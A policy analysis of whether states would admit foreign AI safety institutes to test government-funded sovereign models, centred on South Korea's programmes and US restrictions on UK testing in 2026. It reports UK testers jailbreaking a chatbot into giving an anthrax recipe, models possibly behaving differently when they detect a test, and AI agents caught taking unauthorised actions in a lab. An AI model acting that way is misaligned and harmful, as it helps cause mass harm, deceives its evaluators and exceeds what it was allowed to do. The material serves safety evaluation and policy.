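# Foreign safety institutes and sovereign AI models: would a state let another state's testers in?

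## Sovereign models, safety institutes and the access a test needs

A sovereign AI model is one that a government funds, owns or sponsors so that its country doesn't have to depend on foreign models. South Korea is building several. Park (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that governments in Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union are also investing in domestic models and computing infrastructure. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and Singapore's AI Safety Institute all do this work, as does the EU AI Office when it tests models.

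Many governments that pay for a model cannot test it well themselves, and the institutes that could belong to other governments. The owner state, whose national model is to be tested, can refuse a foreign institute or admit one from an ally it trusts. It can also take part in a joint test, in which several institutes share the design, runs or analysis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) organises these tests. If the model is public, a foreign institute can test it without asking. Three other options involve no foreign testing of the model. Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's test results as if they were its own. In a peer review, foreign experts examine a state's testing arrangements instead of its model. Under reliance, which is looser than mutual recognition,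 a state uses another authority's assessment in making its own decision, without repeating the work.

### Who can consent to a test

The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning. The Korea Times' *Upstage, Cohere build AI tailored for national data control* (2026), which covers a Korean startup's partnership with a Canadian firm, applies the word to any system built and controlled locally to keep data and infrastructure independent of foreign technology companies. The Korean science ministry is stricter and requires the developer to design the architecture, assemble the data and train the model from scratch, which excludes adaptations of foreign models, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026). Naver Cloud finished among the top four teams on points in January 2026 but was eliminated from the national competition because its model failed the ministry's independence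 test for weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Both definitions concern where a model comes from, but for testing it matters more who can consent to access. If the state owns the model, a minister or an agency can consent. If the state pays and companies build, the company normally holds the weights and the ministry controls the budget, so a foreign tester would in practice need consent from both. If a private national champion owns the model, the company decides, at least on paper. Anthropic, a private American developer, gave the UK institute access to its unreleased model Mythos in April 2026. But a government can still control which foreigners use a model it owns no share in, as Washington did a few months later when it put export controls on several American models, including the newer Mythos 5, according to The Korea Times.

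### South Korea's three programmes

South Korea's oldest programme is a competition for a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can build services on. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched it in 2025, aiming for about 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. Officials have since acknowledged that the field has moved a great deal, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the ministry kept the teams of LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage and dropped Motif Technologies, despite Motif's strong benchmark results. Two finalists should emerge in February 2027. The companies build the models, and the state supplies computing power. It planned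 to increase this from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* (2026).

Part of this competition is already open to outsiders. The best Korean entry ranked about sixth in the world among open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On 9 November LG AI Research also opened a free programming interface to K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its second-round entry (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026). Developers, companies and research institutes need only a key. A foreign safety institute could probably get one too, and would then not need the ministry. It could not get access to the third-round model this way until LG AI Research releases it, and the company wants to finish that model by January 2027.

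The cybersecurity model is a much harder case. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced it in July 2026, just after American export controls had shown how exposed Korea was, and planned it for the end of the year. The ministry chose Naver Cloud on 3 September, and the schedule has slipped since. Naver Cloud now plans a model of roughly 300 billion parameters (weights) for a mid-term review in February 2027, according to an interview with two of its executives in 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*. A ministry official told parliament on 15 October that the government would use the model from 2027, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 해킹 확산에 정부 대응 강화…화이트해커 제도화 추진*.

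LG AI Research is concentrating on a model that finds vulnerabilities and constructs attack paths, and Naver Cloud on one that detects and blocks them. Each model improves by working against the other. After the project ends, the developers want models that can do both. For training they have gathered about 830 terabytes of raw security data, including records of how malicious software entered real systems and what it did there. Korea is therefore deliberately building the ability that a safety institute would most want to measure, and a security service would be especially reluctant to let foreigners see the data used to train it. The evaluators that 장 names are all Korean. They are universities and the Financial Security Institute, with a further check planned at the National Security Research Institute. The consortium and its partners come to 42 organisations, including a nuclear power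 operator and an aircraft maker, and those that supply data might well expect a say before a foreign government's staff got access to the models.

The largest programme, a separate frontier model project, has not started yet. The government plans to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into it from March 2027. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, vice minister Ryu Je-myung wants private investors to match the state's money and describes the future model as an asset for national security. He aims to match the best Chinese models because he thinks competing on equal terms with American companies is unrealistic. On 23 October, Bae gave parliament a range of 2 to 10 trillion parameters for the model, compared with 300 billion to 1 trillion for the competition models.

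At the same hearing, Bae said the government had not decided the venture's legal form or the public share in it, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. An opposition member described a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 5 trillion of it from the state. If shares were proportional to capital, the state would hold a little under a third, and private shareholders could block a test the ministry wanted or propose one it did not want. Ryu has also left open whether foreigners may invest.

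The frontier programme's funding, at least, looks secure. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a science budget with 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The article does not name the frontier programme. But the September draft had 3.85 trillion won for processors, 0.8 trillion for data and 0.025 trillion for talent, or about 4.7 trillion in total, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The 4.6 trillion is probably the same budget line, slightly trimmed.

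### What safety institutes do, and how unequal they are

The UK institute had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to The Indian Express. Its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million for the year. The British figure is a total, but even spread over ten years it would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times the American amount. The UK institute studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It has no regulatory power, but it passes its findings to the developers so that they can fix the faults. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

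Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to the UK's. The Indian Express counts the UK institute among the largest and best-funded in the world, so most states that build models have something smaller or nothing. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A small state could fund an institute and still be unable to recruit the staff it needs.

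Korea sits somewhere in between. It has had its own AI Safety Institute since November 2024, which tests Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, a report based on a visit. The institute examined 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026. For nearly all of them, it published only the model's name and the test headings, so outsiders cannot judge how deep the tests went. People in the Korean industry suspect that the institute did not want to expose the gap between the national models and those of the large American companies, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. Its director now promises to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, so even a domestic institute works within limits that the developer sets.

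### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

A tester with query access can send inputs and read outputs but never holds the weights. That is enough to attack a model's safeguards. The Indian Express describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot declined. After a custom algorithm sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

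A successful attack proves that a model's safeguards can fail. An unsuccessful one proves much less, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or the testers may have stopped too early. The result therefore depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Two institutes with the same query access can reach different conclusions about the same model.

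Testing a safeguards-off version, a copy of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, removes one of these doubts because the tester can measure what the model is able to do. This matters most in long tasks. The UK institute uses a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. If a model refused at step four, the tester would learn nothing about the 28 steps after it. The owner state has reason to hesitate, however, because anyone who can query a safeguards-off version can also use it. For the Korean security model, that would mean giving a foreign government's staff a working attack tool for the length of the test.

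Some testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, often through an interface that the developer controls. They can then see how easily someone could train the refusals away, and they may uncover abilities that no prompt had brought out. Fine-tuning also exposes the tester a little, because the developer can learn from a foreign institute's examples what that institute knows about weapons or hacking.

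The deepest access is to a model's weights and internals. It lets a tester follow the model's calculations as it runs and look for signs that it detects a test and behaves differently because of it. The UK institute studies this problem. Outputs alone can hardly settle it, because a model that behaves well only when tested produces the same outputs during a test as one that always behaves well. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so this kind of access depends largely on whether a developer can show a tester the internals without handing over the weights.

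When testers get access matters, as well as how much access they get. If they test a model before release, the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. After an open-weight release, nobody can recall the copies. None of these kinds of access includes information about how the model was trained. The UK institute's researchers receive no such information about the leading models, though few government testers are better placed to ask for it.

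The system available through a public interface may also differ from the one a government uses. Developers can reach Upstage's Solar Pro 4 through OpenRouter, a global platform. According to The Korea Times' *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on gov't network* (2026), Korean civil servants use the model with access to laws and administrative documents, inside a closed administrative network that passed a security review by the National Intelligence Service. A foreign tester could study the model on OpenRouter at length and still learn little about how it behaves in the ministries.

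### The missing precedent

A limited search of public sources found no case of a government giving a foreign safety institute confidential access to a model that the government had funded. This is weak evidence that governments refuse, because such an arrangement could easily stay secret and perhaps nobody has asked.

The closest thing in Korea is a test of performance. For the August round of the competition, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis, a private evaluator that ranks models from many countries, to score the four remaining entries. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reported that its index counted for 25 of the 100 points. A Korean agency's own benchmark counted for 15, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. The ministry thus let an outside body's scores affect which national teams survived, and accepted a public ranking in which LG AI Research, the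 winner of the first round, came last. But Artificial Analysis is not an arm of a foreign state, and its index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, not whether a model can plan an attack.

In the Mythos test, unlike the Korean example, a foreign government's institute examined an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with that access, published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Korea had signed a cooperation agreement on AI safety with Anthropic in June, yet 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보* reported that Bae admitted to parliament in October that Korea had no access to Mythos. But the Mythos test did not involve a government consenting to a test of its own model. Anthropic could treat the British test as a way to strengthen a product, whereas Bae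 calls frontier AI a national strategic asset. The evidence on foreign testers comes mostly from private American models like this one, from open-weight models that need no permission, and from inspection regimes in other fields, and none of it applies to a sovereign model without further argument.

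## The case for keeping foreign testers out

Governments that want to keep foreign testers away from a model tend to regard it as a strategic asset. In July 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the Korean science minister, predicted that governments would tighten their control over frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he told reporters, according to The Korea Times. He was talking about control in general, not safety tests. A senior American official addressed testing directly in September, after the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The official told Politico that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

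In one way, a model is harder to open to inspectors than a nuclear arsenal. Inspectors can count warheads without being able to fire them, but to find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to let it try. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes how the UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network, then ran two OpenAI models against it without their usual safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in just over five hours with no human help. Nobody was defending the network, so a real company would probably be harder to attack, though the institute regards its results as a minimum.

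American officials know what a government can do with a model like Anthropic's Mythos. The company's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Another argument, narrower and harder to answer, concerns timing. A capable model can find unknown flaws in software, and a foreign institute that tests a new model first may learn of them while the owner state's systems are still open to attack. Much of that software runs in many countries, so a flaw in a browser or an operating system exposes the owner state's hospitals and ministries along with everyone else's. The flaw stays dangerous until the maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Two British government pilots used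 frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and officials have been trying to shorten repair times, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Until the repairs are complete, an attacker could use the same list to choose targets. An owner state can worry about leaks even if it trusts the institute, because each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw might reveal it.

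A state might also object that a foreign tester could copy the model, or that what the tester learns could reach its home country's intelligence services. And a poor result could embarrass a government that has presented the model as a national achievement.

### What the United States did in 2026

The fullest record of a government acting on these views comes from the United States. Private companies built and own the models involved, so the government had to work through those companies.

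By early May, US officials had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June the White House published an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. The government was to see the models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

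On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two new Anthropic models. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards for selected security teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

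Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Allies got no special treatment. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost that access within days. Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

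Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), all of them American. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, he dropped the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported.

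Over the summer the government also restricted which Americans could use new models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who got access to the most powerful models of both companies. The White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

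Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only. The UK institute missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies to hold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day.

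This request may not explain the missing model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. UK officials quoted by the Financial Times saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The request meant the companies had to either withhold models from the institute or risk annoying the White House, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report.

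The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by 11 October.

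Neither government appears to have published the terms of the reversal, so it is unclear whether American agencies still test models first. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's December results show that it has since had access to a newer OpenAI model, but not whether it had access before release. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no legal power to demand a model, so the White House or a developer could withdraw access again.

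### Refusal and domestic review first

Two policies could have kept the British institute away from a new model in September. The owner state could refuse ever to give foreign testers the model, because it does not want them to know what the model can do. Or it could review the model domestically first, and give it to them after repairing its own systems. The argument from timing supports only domestic review first, since the danger passes once the repairs are complete.

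Most of what the United States did is consistent with a policy of reviewing models domestically before sharing them with partners. The September request was the only one of these measures aimed specifically at a foreign safety institute, and the official who explained it said American agencies would review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners got them. Anthropic likewise wrote that it was working with the government to bring Mythos 5.1 to international partners "as quickly as possible" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In June, too, American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 back first, four days before the general restriction ended.

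The June directive looks more like refusal, and the best evidence for that is the answer to Britain. But the directive covered every foreigner, and the government was apparently worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Foreign institutes lost access along with everybody else. The UK institute had already seen the model, since it helped to attack those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Britain was also asking for access for the whole country, including its businesses, and the words "zero chance" come from one unnamed person.

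The official's account of September also calls for some caution. The official said that reviewing models domestically first was "our policy with every new frontier model", but the British institute had early access to Mythos in April and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have reviewed both models first. If they did not, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

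If the American review lasts until the developer releases the model, it has the same effect as refusal, because a foreign institute loses the advantage of testing early. The executive order mentions 30 days, but the White House set no public deadline for the review it requested in September. RUSI objects that nobody outside the government can see the criteria either, and contrasts this with the EU AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models rest on published law. Lutnick said of the June talks that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), but a foreign government could hardly tell from this what it was waiting for. An owner state that intended to admit foreign testers later could publish a maximum waiting time.

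The value of going first also depends on whether the new model can do anything that other models cannot. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the June restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were only slightly ahead of their rivals, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi 2.7, and that the ban was getting in the way of people who find and repair flaws. Chatham House doubts that such restrictions can stop the technology from spreading, and argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

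These are good reasons to doubt that the head start was worth much in June, although Anthropic and its customers had a commercial interest in saying so. The argument was weaker by December. The UK institute reported that the two OpenAI models had done original security research on their own, which it had not seen a model do before. A government that had such a model some weeks before anyone else could probably fix many security flaws in that time.

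### Does the argument carry over to sovereign models?

A government has more political reason to protect a model it paid for than one built by a private company. If a foreign tester leaked anything, ministers would have to explain to parliament why they had let the tester in. By contrast, they would have had little to do with Anthropic's decision to admit British testers to Mythos.

The owner state can also refuse more easily than Washington could. Washington had to rely on requests and on an export rule whose legal basis experts considered shaky, because users reach these models over the internet and nothing physically leaves the country. A ministry that funds a model could write into the contract that no foreign government may test it without permission. The developer might not object, because a company that builds a model mainly for its own government has much less to gain from foreign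 access than Anthropic, which sells to customers in many countries and pressed for an end to the June restrictions.

On the other hand, most national models are weaker than the leading American ones, and testing a weaker model reveals less. Bae said in July that Korean developers were receiving support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics processors, while a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors. That is about 14 to 20 times as many, and the newer processors are also faster. A foreign agency looking for flaws in Korean software would do better to use a stronger model it can already get. Anthropic made a similar argument in defence of Fable 5 in June, and the argument is more convincing for a model that is clearly behind the leading ones.

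Many national models are open-weight, so the states that own them can at most delay foreign testing until release. The American review process applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

A test can also reveal more than a model's general ability. Korea's planned cybersecurity model will probably be less capable overall than the best American models, but it may learn from its training data where particular Korean networks are weak. A foreign tester could then discover weaknesses that it could not learn about from any American model. The case for keeping foreigners out, at least for a time, is therefore stronger for this model than for the general-purpose models in the Korean competition. The case would also become stronger for Korea's frontier programme if its model came close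 to the best Chinese ones.

RUSI warns that the American restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models, which is one reason more governments may soon face this decision. It mentions a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans to build what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. If that model succeeds, Britain will have to decide whether and when to let American testers see it.

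Domestic review first also assumes that the state has people who can do the review. The United States has CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A state without a capable institute could still do part of the work. It could run the model on its own networks and fix the flaws the model finds before inviting foreign testers. Bae's plan to use the security model in the public sector first would allow for that. But finding flaws in government software takes less expertise than measuring whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A state without experts who can answer those questions will never let foreign testers in if it insists on answering them first.

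## The case for admitting a trusted ally

British ministers and several policy analysts think a government that keeps every foreign tester out would do better to admit one or two close partners under confidentiality, because their testers could find things in the model that its own staff would miss. The evidence for this comes from American models that private companies built and chose to share.

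Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls London the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model. She bases this partly on Britain's record and partly on the national security information that government institutes have and AI companies lack. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and none remained at release. A state that owned such a model but had few weapons specialists could easily have missed them.

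The British government argues that AI risks cross borders. "No country can tackle them alone," a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain has an interest in saying so, because it doesn't yet have a sovereign frontier model and its institute would have little to do without other countries' models.

### The tests of 2024

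In late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each let the American and British institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), test a model before release. Anthropic's was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's was o1, released on 5 December. In both cases the British institute was the foreign tester and worked alongside the American one.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests and checked the results for faults that might have made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the test environments, then ran the full set and reviewed the results. Each institute ran its own tests, but they helped each other improve the methods and interpret the findings. Anthropic received the first findings before it released the model.

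The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model solved 32.5 percent of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and Sonnet solved 36 percent of the ones at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29 percent for the best comparison model. Both institutes could usually get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests.

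The American institute published its biology results. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The British institute withheld its biology findings without giving a reason, and did the same a month later, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

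The o1 tests covered the other three areas but not safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber tests. The o1 version the institutes received often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and they warned that a better-prepared version might score higher. A less experienced institute could have mistaken those faults for a lack of ability. An owner state would hope to gain this kind of expertise from an ally, and its own staff could learn it by working on the same test.

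Some of the terms would probably suit an owner state. The developers saw the findings first, and the institutes published the Sonnet results four weeks after that model's release and the o1 results 13 days after o1's. The institutes also warned against taking the Sonnet results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. A government that admitted an ally on these terms would still decide for itself whether to release its model. But it would have to negotiate the length of access and the confidentiality terms from scratch, because the two summaries give neither. It would also get only a partial answer, because the institutes expected ordinary users, who would have more time, to find further ways of improving Sonnet's performance and defeating its safeguards.

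### Mythos Preview and the agreements behind the access

By April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute could get access to Claude Mythos Preview, which no other government body outside the United States had. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers only cyberattacks. It reports success rates and how far the model got through simulated attacks, but names no unpatched flaws in real software. The institute also advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

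The testing let Britain warn its companies about a model that was not yet public. It also gave Anthropic an independent measurement that security experts cited widely, according to The Indian Express.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to defeat early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Access seems to have deepened in the year or so after the first joint test. An owner state could also expand access gradually, starting with a few weeks of query access to a nearly finished model and allowing more only if nothing leaks.

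All of this rests on voluntary agreements, and no law obliges the companies to take part. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and CEPA adds Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six AI governance arrangements and included developers' voluntary commitments because they govern the most capable systems in practice. He rated them the weakest institutional design of the six, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

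Two governments could agree on more than an institute and a company can, including which officials may see a sovereign model's test results, what security clearance the testers need and what happens to the records afterwards. Many allies already have agreements on handling each other's classified information, which could serve as a starting point.

### What to share with one ally and what with many

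In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers how much information about a test the British and American institutes should share beyond their two countries. These institutes know more than other members of the Network because the leading companies are in their countries. She sorts information into three tiers, based on whether it is sensitive or proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

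| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute, research plans | Share by default | Other institutes grow faster and repeat less work |
| Standards for choosing and testing models | Share by default | Institutes can design and interpret tests better |
| Standards for estimating and managing risk | Share by default | States can agree on the evidence even if each sets its own limits |
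| Testing software, such as the UK's Inspect | Share by default | Other institutes can contribute sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default | An international reporting system becomes easier to build |
| Preliminary research | Decide case by case | Saves work, but may help developers build more capable models |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Decide case by case | Improve foresight, but may give criminals a reason to seek out a model |
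| Detailed test methods | Decide case by case | More institutes could run tests, but a leak would help people misuse models |
| Test results, once the model is public | Decide case by case | Build trust among institutes, but too much detail may upset the developer |
| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network | A leak would expose weaknesses and make theft of a model easier |
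| Test results before release | Keep from the Network | Commercial or geopolitical rivals could benefit, and developers could lose trust |
| Access to unreleased models | Keep from the Network | Same risks |
| Weights, training data and technical secrets | Keep from the Network | Same risks |

Thurnherr allows that the British and American institutes might still share the most sensitive items with particular trusted allies. An owner state would be entering that kind of arrangement if it admitted one foreign institute to an unreleased model. She mentions the possibility only briefly and does not say which allies would qualify or on what terms, but her reasons also apply to this case. A British institute that tested a South Korean model could promise the South Korean government not to pass the results to the rest of the Network, much as she advises it to protect British and American companies'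 secrets.

An owner state with few experts could get Inspect and the general standards by asking, but institutes hesitate to circulate their techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. The state might therefore find it easier to get experienced testers to visit than to get their methods in writing.

### Whose consent the Seoul commitments call for

In May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments concern risk assessment in general, but their wording bears on who may choose a foreign tester. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers should consider "as appropriate" the results of outside evaluations, such as those by independent third-party evaluators, their home governments (where the companies are headquartered) and "other bodies their governments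 deem appropriate". Companies should also give "trusted actors", including the home government or a body appointed for the purpose, details that are too sensitive to publish.

The home government can therefore bring in a foreign institute by naming it as an appropriate body, but the Seoul text gives the government no explicit veto. A company could invite the same institute as an independent evaluator without asking anyone, although its government might object that another state's institute is not independent. The company's consent matters in every case, because the commitments are voluntary and cover only considering results, not giving anyone a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold models from British testers, claiming a say that the Seoul text does not explicitly give it.

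The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Naver, whose subsidiary is building Korea's cybersecurity model, among the first signatories of the AI safety commitments. The Korean government is both Naver's home government and the model's funder, so the ministry could propose a foreign tester in either role. But the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which excludes a national model that is clearly behind them. A state that wants a foreign test of its model would do better to write it into the funding contract.

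That contract could also set the timetable. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), which examines the same commitments, proposes that developers disclose which outside bodies will evaluate a model and how long those bodies will have. If a ministry asked for this information before training began, the developer would find it harder to drop the foreign tester as the release date approached.

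### What if the goodwill runs out?

Access that a company or government grants as a favour can end at any time, as it did when the British institute was not given Mythos 5.1. A tester that needs an invitation might also be tempted to go easy on its host, though the evidence for this is mixed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the British government did not criticise Anthropic directly over the missing model. Yet The Next Web also counts the institute among the most direct critics of how AI agents behave, and reports that in August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab. Within weeks, the institute went without access to Anthropic's next model, but no public evidence connects the two events.

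Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the UK institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust". He credited Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The September request is hard to reconcile with that description, but the White House dropped it within weeks, and a less trusted partner might have waited longer. South Korea, Japan and France are outside the Five Eyes, so an agreement between Britain and any of them would need another basis for trust, such as an existing defence relationship.

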